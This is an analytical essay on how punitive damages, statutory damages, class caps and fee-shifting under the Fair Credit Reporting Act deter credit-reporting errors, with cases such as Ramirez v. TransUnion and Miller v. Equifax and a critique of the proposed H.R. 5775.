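In February 2011, six months after the Third Circuit's decision, Ramirez and his wife went to a Nissan dealership to buy a car. The salesman refused to sell it to him because he was on "a terrorist list". TransUnion had matched him to two men with similar names but different middle names. Ramirez was born in 1976, while one of the men was born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s. His wife bought the car in her own name.

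When Ramirez called TransUnion, its staff repeatedly told him there was no alert. After the two mailings arrived, he cancelled a family trip to Mexico, consulted a lawyer, and finally got the alert removed by asking in writing. In February 2012 he sued on behalf of himself and 8,184 others who had received the same letter between January and July 2011.

The jury found three willful violations: unreasonable matching procedures, incomplete disclosure of consumers' files, and failure to send a summary of their rights with the letter. It awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, or about $60 million in all. The punitive damages total almost exactly $52 million, which suggests the jurors chose a round total and divided it among the 8,185 people.

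TransUnion argued that both kinds of damages should be limited to what the product had earned in 2011. The trial judge refused to consider the revenue figures because TransUnion had chosen not to show them to the jury. On the economic account, revenue is also the wrong measure, because a product that earns little can do a lot of harm, and giving back the earnings would not pay for that harm.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the findings of willfulness. The judges wrote that they might have faced "a difficult question" if the case had preceded *Cortez*, but that *Cortez* made it easy. One jury had found matching by name alone merely negligent, but another could find it willful after an appeals court had criticized the practice. *Cortez* had given TransUnion clear notice of its duty, which exposed the company to punitive damages for continuing the practice.

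The two cases are weaker evidence that punitive damages stop bad practices. The first award and an appeals court's criticism did not end matching by name alone. The practice ended in 2013, when Accuity made software changes that TransUnion had requested earlier. Ramirez had sued by then, but the jury did not reach its $60 million verdict until 2017, so the verdict cannot have caused the change. The threat of such a verdict might have contributed.

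The Ninth Circuit also held that the punitive award was too large. Punitive damages were about 6.5 times the statutory damages. The judges allowed a ratio of no more than 4 to 1 because they considered the statutory damages substantial, at close to the $1,000 maximum per class member and $8 million in total. This reduced the punitive damages to $3,936.88 per class member and the whole judgment to about $40 million.

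Whether a 4 to 1 ratio was enough for deterrence depends on how many other victims recovered damages. A class action raises p because it includes people who would never have sued alone. But this class covered less than seven months of a practice that lasted more than a decade, and only people who had asked for their files. False matches were also about ten times as common before November 2010. Other lawsuits may have compensated some of the remaining victims, but it seems unlikely that TransUnion compensated one in five victims overall, the share at which a 4 to 1 ratio would be enough.

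### Who could recover

The parties agreed before trial that TransUnion had sent credit reports on only 1,853 of the 8,185 people to lenders or other third parties during those seven months. The other 6,332 had the same false alert, but there was no evidence that anyone outside TransUnion and its contractor had seen it in that period. TransUnion argued that these people had no concrete injury and therefore no standing.

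The Ninth Circuit disagreed, two to one. The majority held that the alerts had exposed everyone in the class to a real risk of harm, since bureaus keep reports to sell them, often at short notice. Judge Margaret McKeown dissented in part, noting that the jury had heard Ramirez's story in detail but almost nothing about the others, and that there was no evidence any of them had opened the letters. She would have allowed only the 1,853 class members to recover for inaccurate matching, and only Ramirez to recover for the mailings.

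In 2021 the Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion. According to the trade group ACA International, it held that the 1,853 class members had standing on the accuracy claim because their reputations had been injured, and that the rest did not. Each class member must have standing to recover damages, because "standing is not dispensed in gross".

The effect on deterrence depends on how people were harmed. If a false alert harms people only when a lender sees it, then the other 6,332 people were not harmed, and a company that pays for every alert a lender saw has paid for all the harm. But TransUnion's letters also frightened and confused Ramirez, and may have done the same to others. Lenders could also have seen some of the 6,332 alerts before January 2011 or after July 2011. The company does not pay for those harms unless someone proves them, which is difficult in a class of thousands.

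The case then settled for $9 million, which Bloomberg Law's *TransUnion Reaches $9 Million Deal in Terrorist Watch List Suit* (2022) contrasted with the earlier $40 million. People outside the group of 1,853 could join if they showed that a third party had received their alert during the class period, and 147 did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in December 2022 and put the final number of class members at 1,939.

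| Stage | People covered | Amount per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury verdict (2017) | 8,185 | $7,337.30 | About $60 million |
| Ninth Circuit (2020) | 8,185 | $4,921.10 | About $40 million |
| Settlement (2022) | 1,939 | Over $2,200 after fees and costs | $9 million |

In the settlement, TransUnion paid nearly as much as it would have owed the 1,853 people in damages, which would have come to $9.1 million at the Ninth Circuit's rate of $4,921.10 each. The standing rule therefore explains almost all of the drop from $40 million. The class members received less than half of the fund, mainly because their lawyers' fees came out of it. Even so, each got more than the full statutory award. By comparison, other settlements under the Act that the court cited paid $63.29 and $400 a person.

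### Miller v. Equifax

Individual plaintiffs can win much more per person, especially if they prove serious distress. Equifax merged the file of Julie Miller, of Oregon, with that of a woman in another state who had the same name, a similar Social Security number and bad credit. Miller spent two years trying to get the error fixed. Equifax repeatedly told her it had investigated, but it corrected nothing until she sued. At trial, it argued that waiting for a lawsuit was consistent with its "policy". One of its vice presidents called this kind of merger a "reasonable combination" that happened with "regularity".

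In 2013 the jury awarded Miller $18.4 million in punitive damages and $180,000 in compensation. The compensation was entirely for distress and other harm that involved no out-of-pocket loss. Law360's *Miller v. Equifax Information Services LLC* describes the verdict as the largest for an individual consumer under the Act at the time.

In *Miller v. Equifax Information Services LLC* (2014), Judge Anna Brown of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon reduced the punitive damages to $1.62 million. The jury had awarded 102 times the compensatory damages, which she held was clearly unconstitutional. Equifax asked for a ratio of 1 to 1, or $180,000. Brown saw no reason to go so low, since the jury had wanted a severe punishment and Equifax had ignored Miller for two years. She chose 9 to 1, the highest single-digit ratio.

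Other judges have also allowed awards near the top of the range. In *Dixon-Rollins v. Experian* (2010), a Pennsylvania court reduced a punitive award against TransUnion from $500,000 to $270,000, which was also nine times the compensation. It allowed such a high ratio mainly because the company was a repeat offender. In *Brim v. Midland Credit Management* (2011), an Alabama court let stand a punitive award of $623,180, about six times the compensation.

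The size of punitive damages also depends on what a court counts as compensation. Miller asked Brown to include her legal fees and costs of about $250,000. At 9 to 1, that would have allowed $3.87 million in punitive damages. Brown noted that courts disagree on whether to include fees and costs, and counted only the $180,000 in compensatory damages.

Brown acknowledged that constitutional limits on punitive damages conflict with deterrence. She quoted the Alabama court's claim in *Brim*, based on a 1987 appeals court decision, that punitive damages are "the primary factor deterring erroneous reporting" by the industry, but she gave no data to support it. She observed that Equifax had net operating revenue of nearly a billion dollars, and that any award large enough to "sting" would exceed those limits. The $1.62 million she allowed equaled about 14 hours of that revenue.

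On the economic account, the right size for an award depends less on whether it hurts the company financially than on what share of people with mixed files recover anything. A large company and a small one should both fix a matching system if the fix costs less than the damages it prevents, whatever their revenue. A 9 to 1 ratio of punitive to compensatory damages makes up for those who recover nothing only if one person in ten recovers. The jury's ratio of 102 to 1 would be about right if only one in a hundred did.

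Equifax's own expert testified that "only" one to two percent of consumer files contain inaccurate information. Brown took this to mean that two to four million Americans have errors in their reports because of mixed files. If one in ten of even two million people recovered damages, there would be 200,000 recoveries. The industry counted far fewer suits under the Act in 2025, 8,369, and those covered all kinds of companies and violations. Many mixed files probably cause no loss, and people with serious losses are more likely to sue, so the chance of recovery for someone in Miller's position is higher than these totals suggest, though it would have to be very much higher to reach one in ten.

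## Fixed damages without proof of loss

A consumer harmed by a violation may be unable to show how much they lost. If the violation was willful, the Act still lets them claim between $100 and $1,000. This allows more victims to recover something, which raises p, the chance that the company has to pay for any one victim.

The Seventh Circuit explained why the law uses a fixed sum in *Murray v. GMAC Mortgage Corporation* (2006). GMAC Mortgage had asked credit bureaus for the names of potential borrowers and mailed a loan offer to Nancy Murray, who had recently come out of bankruptcy. She argued that it was not the "firm offer of credit" that the Act requires when a lender uses someone's credit history without consent. If she was right, she had lost some privacy and faced a slightly higher risk of identity theft. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the Act provides "modest damages without proof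 of injury" because losses like these are small and hard to quantify.

It is unclear why Congress chose these amounts. The Ninth Circuit noted in *Bateman v. Am. Multi-Cinema, Inc.* (2010) that the congressional record does not explain the choice. Congress has not adjusted the range since 1996, although prices have roughly doubled.

Experian has argued that consumers must prove some loss to get the fixed sum. According to LexBlog, a magistrate judge agreed and refused to let a class action proceed because each member would have had to prove loss separately, but the appeals court rejected this analysis. McKenna and Culhane (2023) report in *Eleventh Circuit rules consumers can recover statutory damages for willful FCRA violations* that every other federal appeals court to address the issue had reached the same conclusion.

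Statutory damages are easy to confuse with civil penalties and punitive damages. The Federal Trade Commission can seek civil penalties for knowing violations, but that money goes to the government. Punitive and statutory damages both go to the consumer, but punitive damages are added to compensation. In a House debate (Congressional Record, *Credit and Debit Card Receipt Clarification Act of 2007*, 2008), Representative Tim Mahoney called the $100 to $1,000 in statutory damages a "fine". The difference between a civil penalty and statutory damages matters because a public agency may choose not to seek a penalty for a minor violation, while any affected consumer can sue for statutory damages.

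Judges compare a punitive award with the plaintiff's compensation, so the fixed sum also gives them a base for comparison when the plaintiff can't prove a loss. At the 4 to 1 ratio the Ninth Circuit allowed in the sanctions-list case, fixed damages of $100 to $1,000 support punitive damages of $400 to $4,000 per person.

### Before and after 1996

Before the 1996 amendment, the Act provided for punitive damages and fee-shifting but not statutory damages, according to notes in the U.S. Code. Comparing the periods before and after the amendment could show how much statutory damages add to the threat of liability.

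There seems to be no published count of suits from before 1996. The claim that punitive damages are the main deterrent to false reports comes from the 1987 appeals decision, so some judges evidently thought the threat worked without fixed damages.

The number of lawsuits grew rapidly in later years. Fisher Phillips' *Fair Credit Reporting Act Suits Have Soared Over Last Decade* cites counts from the legal data company Lex Machina of 1,403 cases in 2009 and 3,665 in 2017. Ellman, an executive at the bureaus' trade association, cited a Lex Machina count of 4,363 for 2020 and blamed uncapped class awards. The association's figure for 2025 is 8,369, but it comes from other sources and may not be comparable.

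The fixed sum and the lack of a cap were in place throughout these years, so neither can explain the growth by itself. A Fisher Phillips lawyer also pointed to fee-shifting and rising expectations of privacy. Even a count from the 1990s would be hard to interpret, because the 1996 legislation also made banks and debt collectors liable for the first time.

The effect on class actions is easier to see. Within a few years, consumers were seeking statutory damages on behalf of whole classes, and defendants were objecting. In *Washington v. CSC Credit Services Inc* (2000), consumers sought statutory, compensatory and punitive damages from two bureaus over reports sold to insurers, and the Fifth Circuit overturned at least part of an order letting them represent a class. In *In re Trans Union Corp. Privacy Litigation*, TransUnion argued that nobody could bring a class action for statutory damages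 under the Act. In 2004 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin refused to allow a class, partly because uncapped damages could be far out of proportion to the harm. Two years later the Seventh Circuit, which covers Wisconsin, rejected that reasoning in Murray's case.

### Adding up small claims

A class action for damages is only practical if most of the important questions are the same for everyone. GMAC had sent similar offers to about 1.2 million people, and if each had to prove a loss, the court would need to examine each person's circumstances. With a fixed sum, it can concentrate on whether GMAC willfully broke the law. The Seventh Circuit therefore allowed Murray to give up any claim for actual damages on behalf of the class, and noted that anyone with a large loss could leave the class and sue separately.

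A company owes a class of 10,000 people $1 million at $100 each, or $10 million at $1,000 each. For a class of 1 million people, it owes $100 million or $1 billion at those rates.

According to the economic account of damages, these totals can be much too high, because a sum that works well when few victims sue can be excessive when all of them recover. Suppose a violation costs each person $5 on average. If one victim in twenty recovers $100, the company pays for exactly the harm it caused. If a class action wins $100 for every victim, the company pays twenty times the harm, even before punitive damages.

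Easterbrook wrote that the practical alternative to class actions is punitive damages, "not a fusillade of small-stakes claims". If only a few people will sue, each award has to be large to deter the company, while a class action can deter it equally well with small awards to everyone. The Act allows punitive damages and a class action in the same case, which makes it more likely that the total will exceed what deterrence requires.

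Settlements can be far smaller than these totals. GMAC tentatively agreed to pay $950,000, less than $1 for each of the 1.2 million recipients. The statutory minimum for that many people would have been $120 million. Murray would have received $3,000, three times the statutory maximum. The Seventh Circuit called the deal "untenable" because the other class members should have received more if the case was strong, and Murray should have received nothing if it was hopeless.

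### The receipt cases

In 2003 Congress amended the Act to make card receipts less useful to thieves. Merchants may not print more than the last five digits of a card number "or the expiration date". The rule forbids both, but many merchants shortened the number and kept printing the date, thinking this was enough. Representative Michele Bachmann, a sponsor of the bill that later protected these merchants, made the same mistake in the House debate when she described the rule as a choice between shortening the number and omitting the date.

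The rule took full effect in December 2006, and by May 2008 consumers had filed more than 500 suits. Congress later found that none of the suits alleged harm to anyone's identity, and that experts agreed a properly shortened card number prevents fraud even if the receipt shows the expiration date.

One defendant was Havana Harry's, a Florida restaurant with 75 employees and more than 4,000 customers a week. If 2,000 different people paid by card each week, every week of receipts would add at least $200,000 to its potential liability. Another defendant, a family-owned woodworking supplier in Minnesota, had already spent more than $30,000 on legal costs. *Rule 23(b)(3) and the Superiority of Class Actions* (Walls, 2013) describes a third small business, Mama Mia, which had about $40,000 in net assets and faced statutory damages of $4.6 million to $46 million.

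In June 2008 Congress declared that merchants who had printed expiration dates on receipts since December 2004, but otherwise followed the receipt rule, had not violated it willfully. This applied even to pending suits, unless they had reached a final judgment. Merchants still had to remove the date from then on, and consumers could still recover proven losses from a negligent merchant.

The bill passed the House unanimously, but opposing lawyers attacked it as retroactive immunity for breaking the law, according to Roll Call's *A Clarification or Trial Lawyer Hit?* (2008). Ed Mierzwinski of the U.S. Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization, conceded that some of the suits may have been frivolous, but he called the law an overreaction in American Banker's *Merchants Freed From Litigation For Early FACTA Violations*.

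The suits do seem to have changed what merchants did. Representative Melissa Bean, another sponsor, told the House that most businesses had updated their cash registers since the suits began. AMC, a cinema chain, acted within two weeks of a class action over its ticket machines, which had printed the first four and last four digits of customers' card numbers. (The 2008 law did not protect AMC, because it covered only expiration dates.)

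AMC had printed more than 290,000 of these receipts in about eight weeks, so it faced damages of $29 million to $290 million. In 2006 its revenue was about $1.68 billion and its costs were about $1.66 billion, so even the minimum award would have exceeded the roughly $20 million left over. The Ninth Circuit inferred that "the specter of a substantial damages award" was part of why AMC acted so fast.

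This is fairly direct evidence that the threat of fixed damages can change a company's behavior. But the fix was unusually easy, since a merchant can check its compliance by looking at a receipt. Improving the accuracy of hundreds of millions of credit files is much harder. Merchants also removed the expiration dates even though the dates put hardly anyone at risk, which suggests that fixed damages can push companies to follow a clear rule whether or not it prevents much harm.

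### Whether the law screens out trivial claims

Critics argue that fixed damages lead lawyers to pursue the wrong cases. Johnston (2017), in *High Cost, Little Compensation, No Harm to Deter*, examined 510 consumer class actions in the federal court for northern Illinois from 2010 to 2012. More than half sought statutory damages without alleging harm to the plaintiff. A violation that harms nobody but affects a million people can be worth more to a lawyer than one that seriously harms a few hundred, so Johnston concludes that lawyers probably neglect the more harmful cases. In some types of case, lawyers' fees averaged three to four times what the class received. The sample also includes suits over debt collection, electronic transfers and unwanted calls, so only part of it concerns the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

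One reply is that only willful violations lead to statutory damages. The Ninth Circuit wrote in AMC's case that a willful violation "is not merely 'technical'". *Safeco* also protects a merchant whose reading of the law was reasonable, and some of the merchants in the receipt cases might have won on that basis. But a company that did not act willfully can still spend a lot on lawyers before a court rules in its favor. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that once a judge certifies a class, the potential damages can push a defendant to settle even a weak claim.

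The other reply is that plaintiffs must have standing. Federal courts now turn away people without a concrete injury, and the Illinois Supreme Court's *Fausett v. Walgreen Co* (2025) shows that state courts may do the same. In 2019 Calley Fausett added money to a prepaid debit card at a Walgreens store and received receipts showing ten of the card's sixteen digits. She sued on behalf of a class she said included at least 1,596,850 people, which would have meant a minimum of about $160 million in statutory damages.

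Fausett had filed the receipt away and could not name anyone who had seen it except the cashier, herself and her lawyers. Lower courts in Illinois let the case proceed because the state's standing rules are less strict than the federal ones. In November 2025 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, holding that a higher risk of identity theft is not a concrete injury in a suit for money.

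Walgreens responded to its lawsuit very differently from AMC. By Fausett's count, at least 598,893 people added money to their cards after Walgreens had appeared in the case, while its system was still printing too many digits. Walgreens argued that the rule did not cover prepaid cards or cash payments, so it may have seen no reason to fix the system quickly. The threat of statutory damages probably deters a company less when it expects to win.

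Public Justice, a legal advocacy group that sided with Fausett, objected that a company that knowingly broke the law would face no consequences. No court had decided whether Walgreens broke the law, but the objection has some force. If a thief uses a card number from a discarded receipt, the victim may never learn where the thief got it. Fixed damages exist partly because some losses are hard to prove, and a strict standing rule can shut out people with such losses.

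In state court, whether a plaintiff must show an injury can depend on the statute's wording. The Illinois Supreme Court contrasted Fausett's case with an earlier one under the state's biometric privacy law, which gives "any person aggrieved" by a violation the right to sue. A violation of that law is enough for a victim to recover $1,000 if it was negligent or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. The Fair Credit Reporting Act says who must pay but does not expressly say who may sue, so the court applied its ordinary requirement of an injury. A state that wanted fixed damages for AI harms could use the broader wording.

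### Caps in other consumer laws

Congress had already dealt with large class claims under the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose the cost of credit. The law originally guaranteed each successful plaintiff at least $100. In 1972 a federal judge refused to let one cardholder represent about 130,000 others against Chemical Bank, partly because the minimum awards would have added up to an absurd total. In *Berkman v. Sinclair Oil Corp.* (1973), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, the plaintiffs' theory implied damages of more than $200 million for each month of credit card purchases in one sales region.

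In 1974 Congress capped a lender's liability in a class action at the lesser of $100,000 or 1 percent of its net worth and removed the minimum recovery for each class member, according to a later court's *Memorandum-Decision and Order*. A Senate committee thought lenders would still have a "meaningful incentive to comply". Congress has since raised the dollar limit, doubling it from $500,000 to $1 million in 2010, according to the U.S. Code's *Civil liability* section.

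Federal law sets similar caps for debt collectors and for companies that handle electronic transfers (*15 USC 1693m*). The federal law against discrimination in lending caps punitive damages instead. None of these caps limits what a class can recover for actual losses.

| Law | Damages for one person, besides proven losses | Limit for a whole class |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | $100 to $1,000 (instead of proven losses), plus unlimited punitive damages | None |
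| Electronic Fund Transfer Act | $100 to $1,000 | $500,000 or 1% of net worth |
| Fair Debt Collection Practices Act | Up to $1,000 | $500,000 or 1% of net worth, plus the named plaintiffs' own awards |
| Truth in Lending Act | Depends on the loan, such as $400 to $4,000 for a typical mortgage | $1 million or 1% of net worth |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Punitive damages up to $10,000 | $500,000 or 1% of net worth |

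In each case the lower figure applies. The Fair Credit Reporting Act is unusual in having no cap. The Seventh Circuit also listed the Credit Repair Organizations Act as uncapped. That act regulates companies that offer to fix people's credit records.

The caps prevent ruin, but they also weaken deterrence. A $500,000 limit is $50 per person for a class of 10,000 and 50 cents per person for a class of 1 million. At $100 a person, a company reaches the limit after 5,000 people, and further violations of the same kind cost it nothing more in statutory damages. Every company worth more than $50 million faces the same $500,000 limit. Mama Mia, with its $40,000 in assets, would have owed at most $400. Inflation also erodes the caps. The Ford Presidential Library's *HR6516 Equal Credit* (1976), a White House file, describes the bill that set the lending discrimination cap at $500,000. The cap has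 not changed since, although prices have risen more than fivefold.

Liability is also easier to incur under the capped laws. A lender that breaks the disclosure rules can owe statutory damages without acting willfully. It can avoid them by proving that the violation was an unintentional error, such as a clerical or computer mistake, and that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors. Misreading the law does not count. A lender also avoids liability if it corrects a mistake within 60 days of discovering it and before the borrower complains or sues.

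Consumers therefore have an easier case to prove under the Truth in Lending Act than under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires them to prove willfulness, but only the Truth in Lending Act limits how much a class can recover. A bill in the current Congress, set out in a House Financial Services Committee (2025) draft, would cap class awards under the Fair Credit Reporting Act at $500,000 or 1 percent of net worth. If the bill kept the willfulness requirement, companies would be protected by both that requirement and the cap.

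## Making the defendant pay the consumer's lawyer

A consumer with a good claim to $1,000 in statutory damages usually needs a lawyer to collect it, and the lawyer's time can easily cost more than the claim is worth. American litigants usually pay their own lawyers, while in England the loser generally pays much of the winner's legal bill. The Fair Credit Reporting Act has a one-way version of the English rule. A company that loses pays the consumer's lawyer, but a consumer who loses pays the company's only if a court finds that the consumer filed something in bad faith or to harass.

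### What a lawyer earns from a small claim

Suppose it takes 100 hours to win a $1,000 claim and the lawyer charges $400 an hour. A client who pays by the hour spends $40,000 to get $1,000. Under a contingency fee, the lawyer takes a share of whatever the client wins and gets nothing if the client loses. The client no longer spends more on the lawyer than the claim brings in, but a lawyer who takes 40 percent earns $400 for 100 hours, or $4 an hour. Hardly any lawyer would take the case on those terms, even if it were certain to succeed. With fee-shifting, the company pays $1,000 to the consumer and $40,000 to the lawyer, provided the judge finds the hours and the rate reasonable.

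The lawyer still earns nothing from a loss, and federal judges generally don't add a bonus for that risk. If the lawyer could earn $250 an hour on other work, the 100 hours cost $25,000, so the case is worth taking only if the chance of winning is at least 62.5 percent, whatever the size of the claim. Under a 40 percent contingency fee, by contrast, a 10 percent chance of winning $1 million is worth $40,000 to the lawyer, while a certain $20,000 is worth only $8,000. In principle, then, fee-shifting leads lawyers to choose claims that are likely to win, rather than the large claims that contingency fees reward.

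Fee-shifting increases deterrence in two ways. It helps more victims find a lawyer, which raises the chance that the company has to pay for any one victim, and it makes each loss more expensive. Suppose a false report costs each victim $2,000, and one victim in a hundred wins that amount and nothing else. The company then pays an average of $20 per victim. If it also pays each winner's lawyer $40,000, the average rises to $420, and its total payments would equal the total harm if one victim in 21 won. The fee in this example is 20 times the compensation. Judges would almost never allow that ratio for punitive damages, but the constitutional limit on punitive damages does not apply to fee awards.

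Even so, few disputes reach court. Wu cites 5.8 million complaints about credit reporting to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2025, or nearly 700 for every lawsuit under the Act that year. Many may be repeats or mistakes, but even if most were, lawsuits would still be uncommon.

### A bill to limit every remedy

The FCRA Liability Harmonization Act, H.R. 5775, would abolish punitive damages and limit class awards and lawyers' fees. Representative Barry Loudermilk, a Georgia Republican, introduced it with five cosponsors on October 17, 2025. Wu notes that a House subcommittee discussed an earlier bill of the same name on September 7, 2017, the day the public learned of the Equifax data breach, in which hackers stole the personal information of 147 million people.

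Lenders and credit bureaus support the current bill. The Consumer Data Industry Association (2025) organized a letter to Congress from 15 groups, and the American Bankers Association also backed the bill (ABA Banking Journal, *House committee advances ABA-backed bills on fair credit liability, check fraud*, 2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved it 27 to 23 on June 30, 2026 (America's Credit Unions, *No NDAA vote this week, HFSC clears anti-fraud bills*).

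Loudermilk offered the committee a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5775* (2026). It is almost identical to the bill U.S. Congress published in 2025, and both contain the same limits:

- The bill deletes the paragraph that allows punitive damages for willful violations.
- A class could recover at most $500,000 or 1 percent of the company's net worth, whichever is less, with no minimum for each member.
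- In a suit by one consumer, the company would pay legal fees and costs of at most $100,000 or 40 percent of the damages, whichever is less. Similar limits apply to class actions.

After the committee vote, Loudermilk said in a statement that he looked forward to a vote by the full House (Office of Rep. Barry Loudermilk, *Rep. Loudermilk Advances Bills in Financial Services Committee*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the House does not appear to have voted on the bill, H.R. 5775. The committee has formally sent the House another bill it approved that day, the *Fair Credit Reporting Reseller Accuracy Act* (U.S. House of Representatives), but there is no sign that it has sent H.R. 5775, which also went to the Judiciary Committee when Loudermilk introduced it.

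H.R. 5775 will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, which is likely with so little time left. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress and win a new committee vote. The 2017 version shows that a failed bill can come back.

### The same claim under the fee cap

Under the bill, a consumer who won $1,000 could make the company pay at most $400 toward $40,000 in legal fees. The lawyer would earn $4 an hour, the same as from a 40 percent contingency fee, but the company would pay it instead of the consumer. Filing a suit in federal court costs about $400, and the limit seems to cover costs as well as fees, so there might be nothing left for the lawyer.

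| Damages the consumer wins | Most the company would pay in fees and costs | Hours this buys at $400 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $400 | 1 |
| $20,000 | $8,000 | 20 |
| $100,000 | $40,000 | 100 |
| $250,000 or more | $100,000 | 250 |

A 100-hour case would therefore need damages of $100,000 before the company paid the lawyer's full fee. The lawyer could also charge the client a share of the damages, since the bill limits only what the company pays. On a $20,000 award, another 40 percent from the client would bring the lawyer's total to $16,000, still below the $40,000 the work cost, and would leave the consumer with $12,000.

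The fee cap can matter more than the loss of punitive damages. Suppose 10,000 people lose $2,000 each, one in a hundred sues and wins, and the court awards punitive damages of four times the compensation. For each winner, the company now pays $2,000 in compensation, $8,000 in punitive damages and $40,000 in fees, an average of $500 per victim. Under the bill it would pay $2,000 in compensation and $800 in fees, an average of $28 per victim. More than four-fifths of the drop comes from the fee cap. The example assumes that just as many people would sue under the bill, which is unlikely if their lawyers can expect $800 for 100 hours of work.

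For someone with a large punitive award, the order is reversed. Julie Miller, whose file Equifax had merged with a stranger's, was left with $180,000 in compensation and $1.62 million in punitive damages, and her legal fees and costs were about $250,000. Under the bill she would have received the $180,000, no punitive damages, and at most $72,000 toward her legal costs.

The cap would also affect cases that matter beyond the money at stake. Sandra Cortez, whom TransUnion matched to a name on the sanctions list, won $50,000 in compensation. Under the cap, TransUnion would have owed at most $20,000 toward the cost of her jury trial and appeal. That appeal led to the ruling that later made it much easier to prove that TransUnion's treatment of Sergio Ramirez was willful. If lawyers can't afford to bring cases like hers, courts will interpret the Act less often, and more companies will be able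 to argue that its meaning was unsettled.

### The same class action under the class cap

In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over a coding error that produced wrong credit scores for three weeks in 2022. The class has about 4 million members, and their lawyers call the deal "by far the largest" class settlement under the Act (Manins, 2026, *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*). Equifax denies that it broke the law, and the settlement needed a judge's approval.

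The $100 million comes to $25 per class member before legal fees, though only people who file valid claims would be paid. If the class had proved a willful violation at trial, the statutory minimum would have been $400 million. Equifax argued that damages for a willful violation would be unconstitutionally large, and the class lawyers listed this argument among the risks of continuing the case.

Under H.R. 5775, the class could have won at most $500,000 at trial, or about 12 cents each. Equifax would have owed at most another $100,000 for the lawyers' fees and costs. At $400 an hour, that covers 250 hours of work in a case that lasted four years. The bill limits what a court can award, so Equifax could still have agreed to pay more, but it would have had little reason to pay $100 million to avoid a risk of $600,000.

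The $500,000 limit covers proven losses as well as statutory damages, unlike the caps in other consumer finance laws. Wu also testified that no other consumer law limits lawyers' fees in this way. The bill would therefore make the Act stricter on plaintiffs than the laws it is supposed to match.

In a class action over negligence, the class's total recovery could not exceed the lowest of three figures: $500,000, 1 percent of the defendant's net worth, or the fees and costs, which were capped at $100,000 or 40 percent of actual damages, whichever was less. The third figure looks like a drafting mistake. It was probably meant to limit the lawyers' fees, but as written it limits the class's recovery. A class that proved $5 million in losses from a bureau's negligence could recover no more than $100,000.

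### Whether the bill affects individual cases

Supporters of the bill often describe it as a change to class actions. The Consumer Data Industry Association writes that the class cap "does not limit damages available to consumers in individual cases", and its president, Dan Smith, wrote that the bill would put "reasonable limits" on punitive damages. Rebecca Kuehn, a lawyer who testified for the bill, told the House subcommittee that it would eliminate punitive damages "in class actions" and preserve individual claims, according to BIIA's *Financial Institutions Subcommittee Examines Credit Reporting and Impact on Access to Credit*.

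The association is right that the $500,000 cap applies only to class actions. But the bill also removes punitive damages from the part of the Act that covers every willful violation, and it caps fees in suits brought by one person. A consumer like Miller could still sue and recover all her proven losses, but she could not get punitive damages and might not find a lawyer. Loudermilk's summary is more accurate than the association's because it lists "eliminates punitive damages" without limiting this to class actions.

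The National Consumer Law Center (2026) and 37 other groups also objected, in a letter to House members the day before the vote, that the fee cap would apply however complicated a case was and would encourage companies to drag cases out. Suppose a company files motions that take the consumer's lawyer 25 hours to answer. At present, the company risks paying another $10,000 if it loses. Once fees reached the cap, which in a $1,000 case would happen within an hour or so, the company would pay only its own lawyers for further delay, and the consumer's lawyer would have to work for nothing. The groups offer no data on how often companies use delay this way.

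### The industry's case for the bill

The industry's strongest point is that businesses settle weak claims to avoid the cost of defending them, which the Consumer Data Industry Association says can reach hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. One-way fee-shifting doesn't help these businesses, because a company that wins still pays its own lawyers.

A fee cap would not help them much either. Suppose a company would spend $40,000 defending a $1,000 claim, and the consumer's lawyer would also do $40,000 of work.

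| Chance that the consumer wins | Company's expected cost now | Expected cost under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $44,100 | $40,140 |
| 80% | $72,800 | $41,120 |

The cap saves the company about $4,000 on the weak claim and about $32,000 on the strong one. In both cases the company would still gain by settling for $15,000, because most of its remaining cost is its own defense. The bill's supporters could answer that a lawyer who expects to lose money at trial can't credibly threaten to go to trial, so the company has less reason to settle. This is probably true, but it applies to the strong claim too.

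The association also complains that the lawyers get most of the money. It reports that members of recent class settlements received between $9 and $2,100 each, while the lawyers received between $200,000 and $28.5 million. This compares one person's payment with the fee for representing everyone. A $3 million fee for a class of 100,000 people is $30 per person, which might be high or low depending on what each member got. It would be better to compare the fee with the total paid to the class, which the association does not give.

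Its example from an individual case is more telling. Darren Striplin, a consumer who sued Experian, would have received $3,078 of a $25,000 settlement offer, and his lawyer the remaining $21,922. When a company offers a single sum to cover both damages and fees, the lawyer's fee reduces what the client receives, and fee-shifting no longer protects the client. Judges could address this by reviewing how such settlements are divided. The bill would instead have limited the fees Experian paid to about $1,200 on a $3,078 award, enough for roughly three hours of work at $400 an hour. Under that limit, Striplin might have had no lawyer and no settlement offer.

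The association also argues that a car dealer or employer can face ruinous liability for a technical mistake in a form, and that unlimited class awards make insurance hard to get, which leads smaller firms to sell out to larger ones. This is a good reason for some cap on class awards, but a limit of 1 percent of net worth would already protect a small firm from ruin. Under that limit alone, a company worth $5 billion would face up to $50 million. The $500,000 ceiling reduces this by 99 percent, so the largest firms gain the most from it.

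Smith points out that federal and state regulators could still enforce the Act if private suits became less profitable. They could, but an agency has to choose among many possible cases and may not pursue one about errors in a single consumer's file.

### Better lawsuits or only more of them

The calculation above implies that fee-shifting should bring in claims likely to win. There seems to be no published study of whether this happens under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Most cases settle, often privately, so researchers can count the suits much more easily than they can judge their merits.

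The counts don't show that fee-shifting caused the recent growth. Suits under the Act rose 37 percent in 2025, but the Consumer Data Industry Association reports much smaller increases under two other laws. Suits under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which also makes a losing company pay the consumer's lawyer, rose 7.8 percent, to 4,534. Suits under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which covers unwanted calls and has no cap on class awards, rose 0.8 percent, to 2,810. If fee-shifting or uncapped awards were driving the increase, suits under at least one of these laws would probably have risen by a similar amount.

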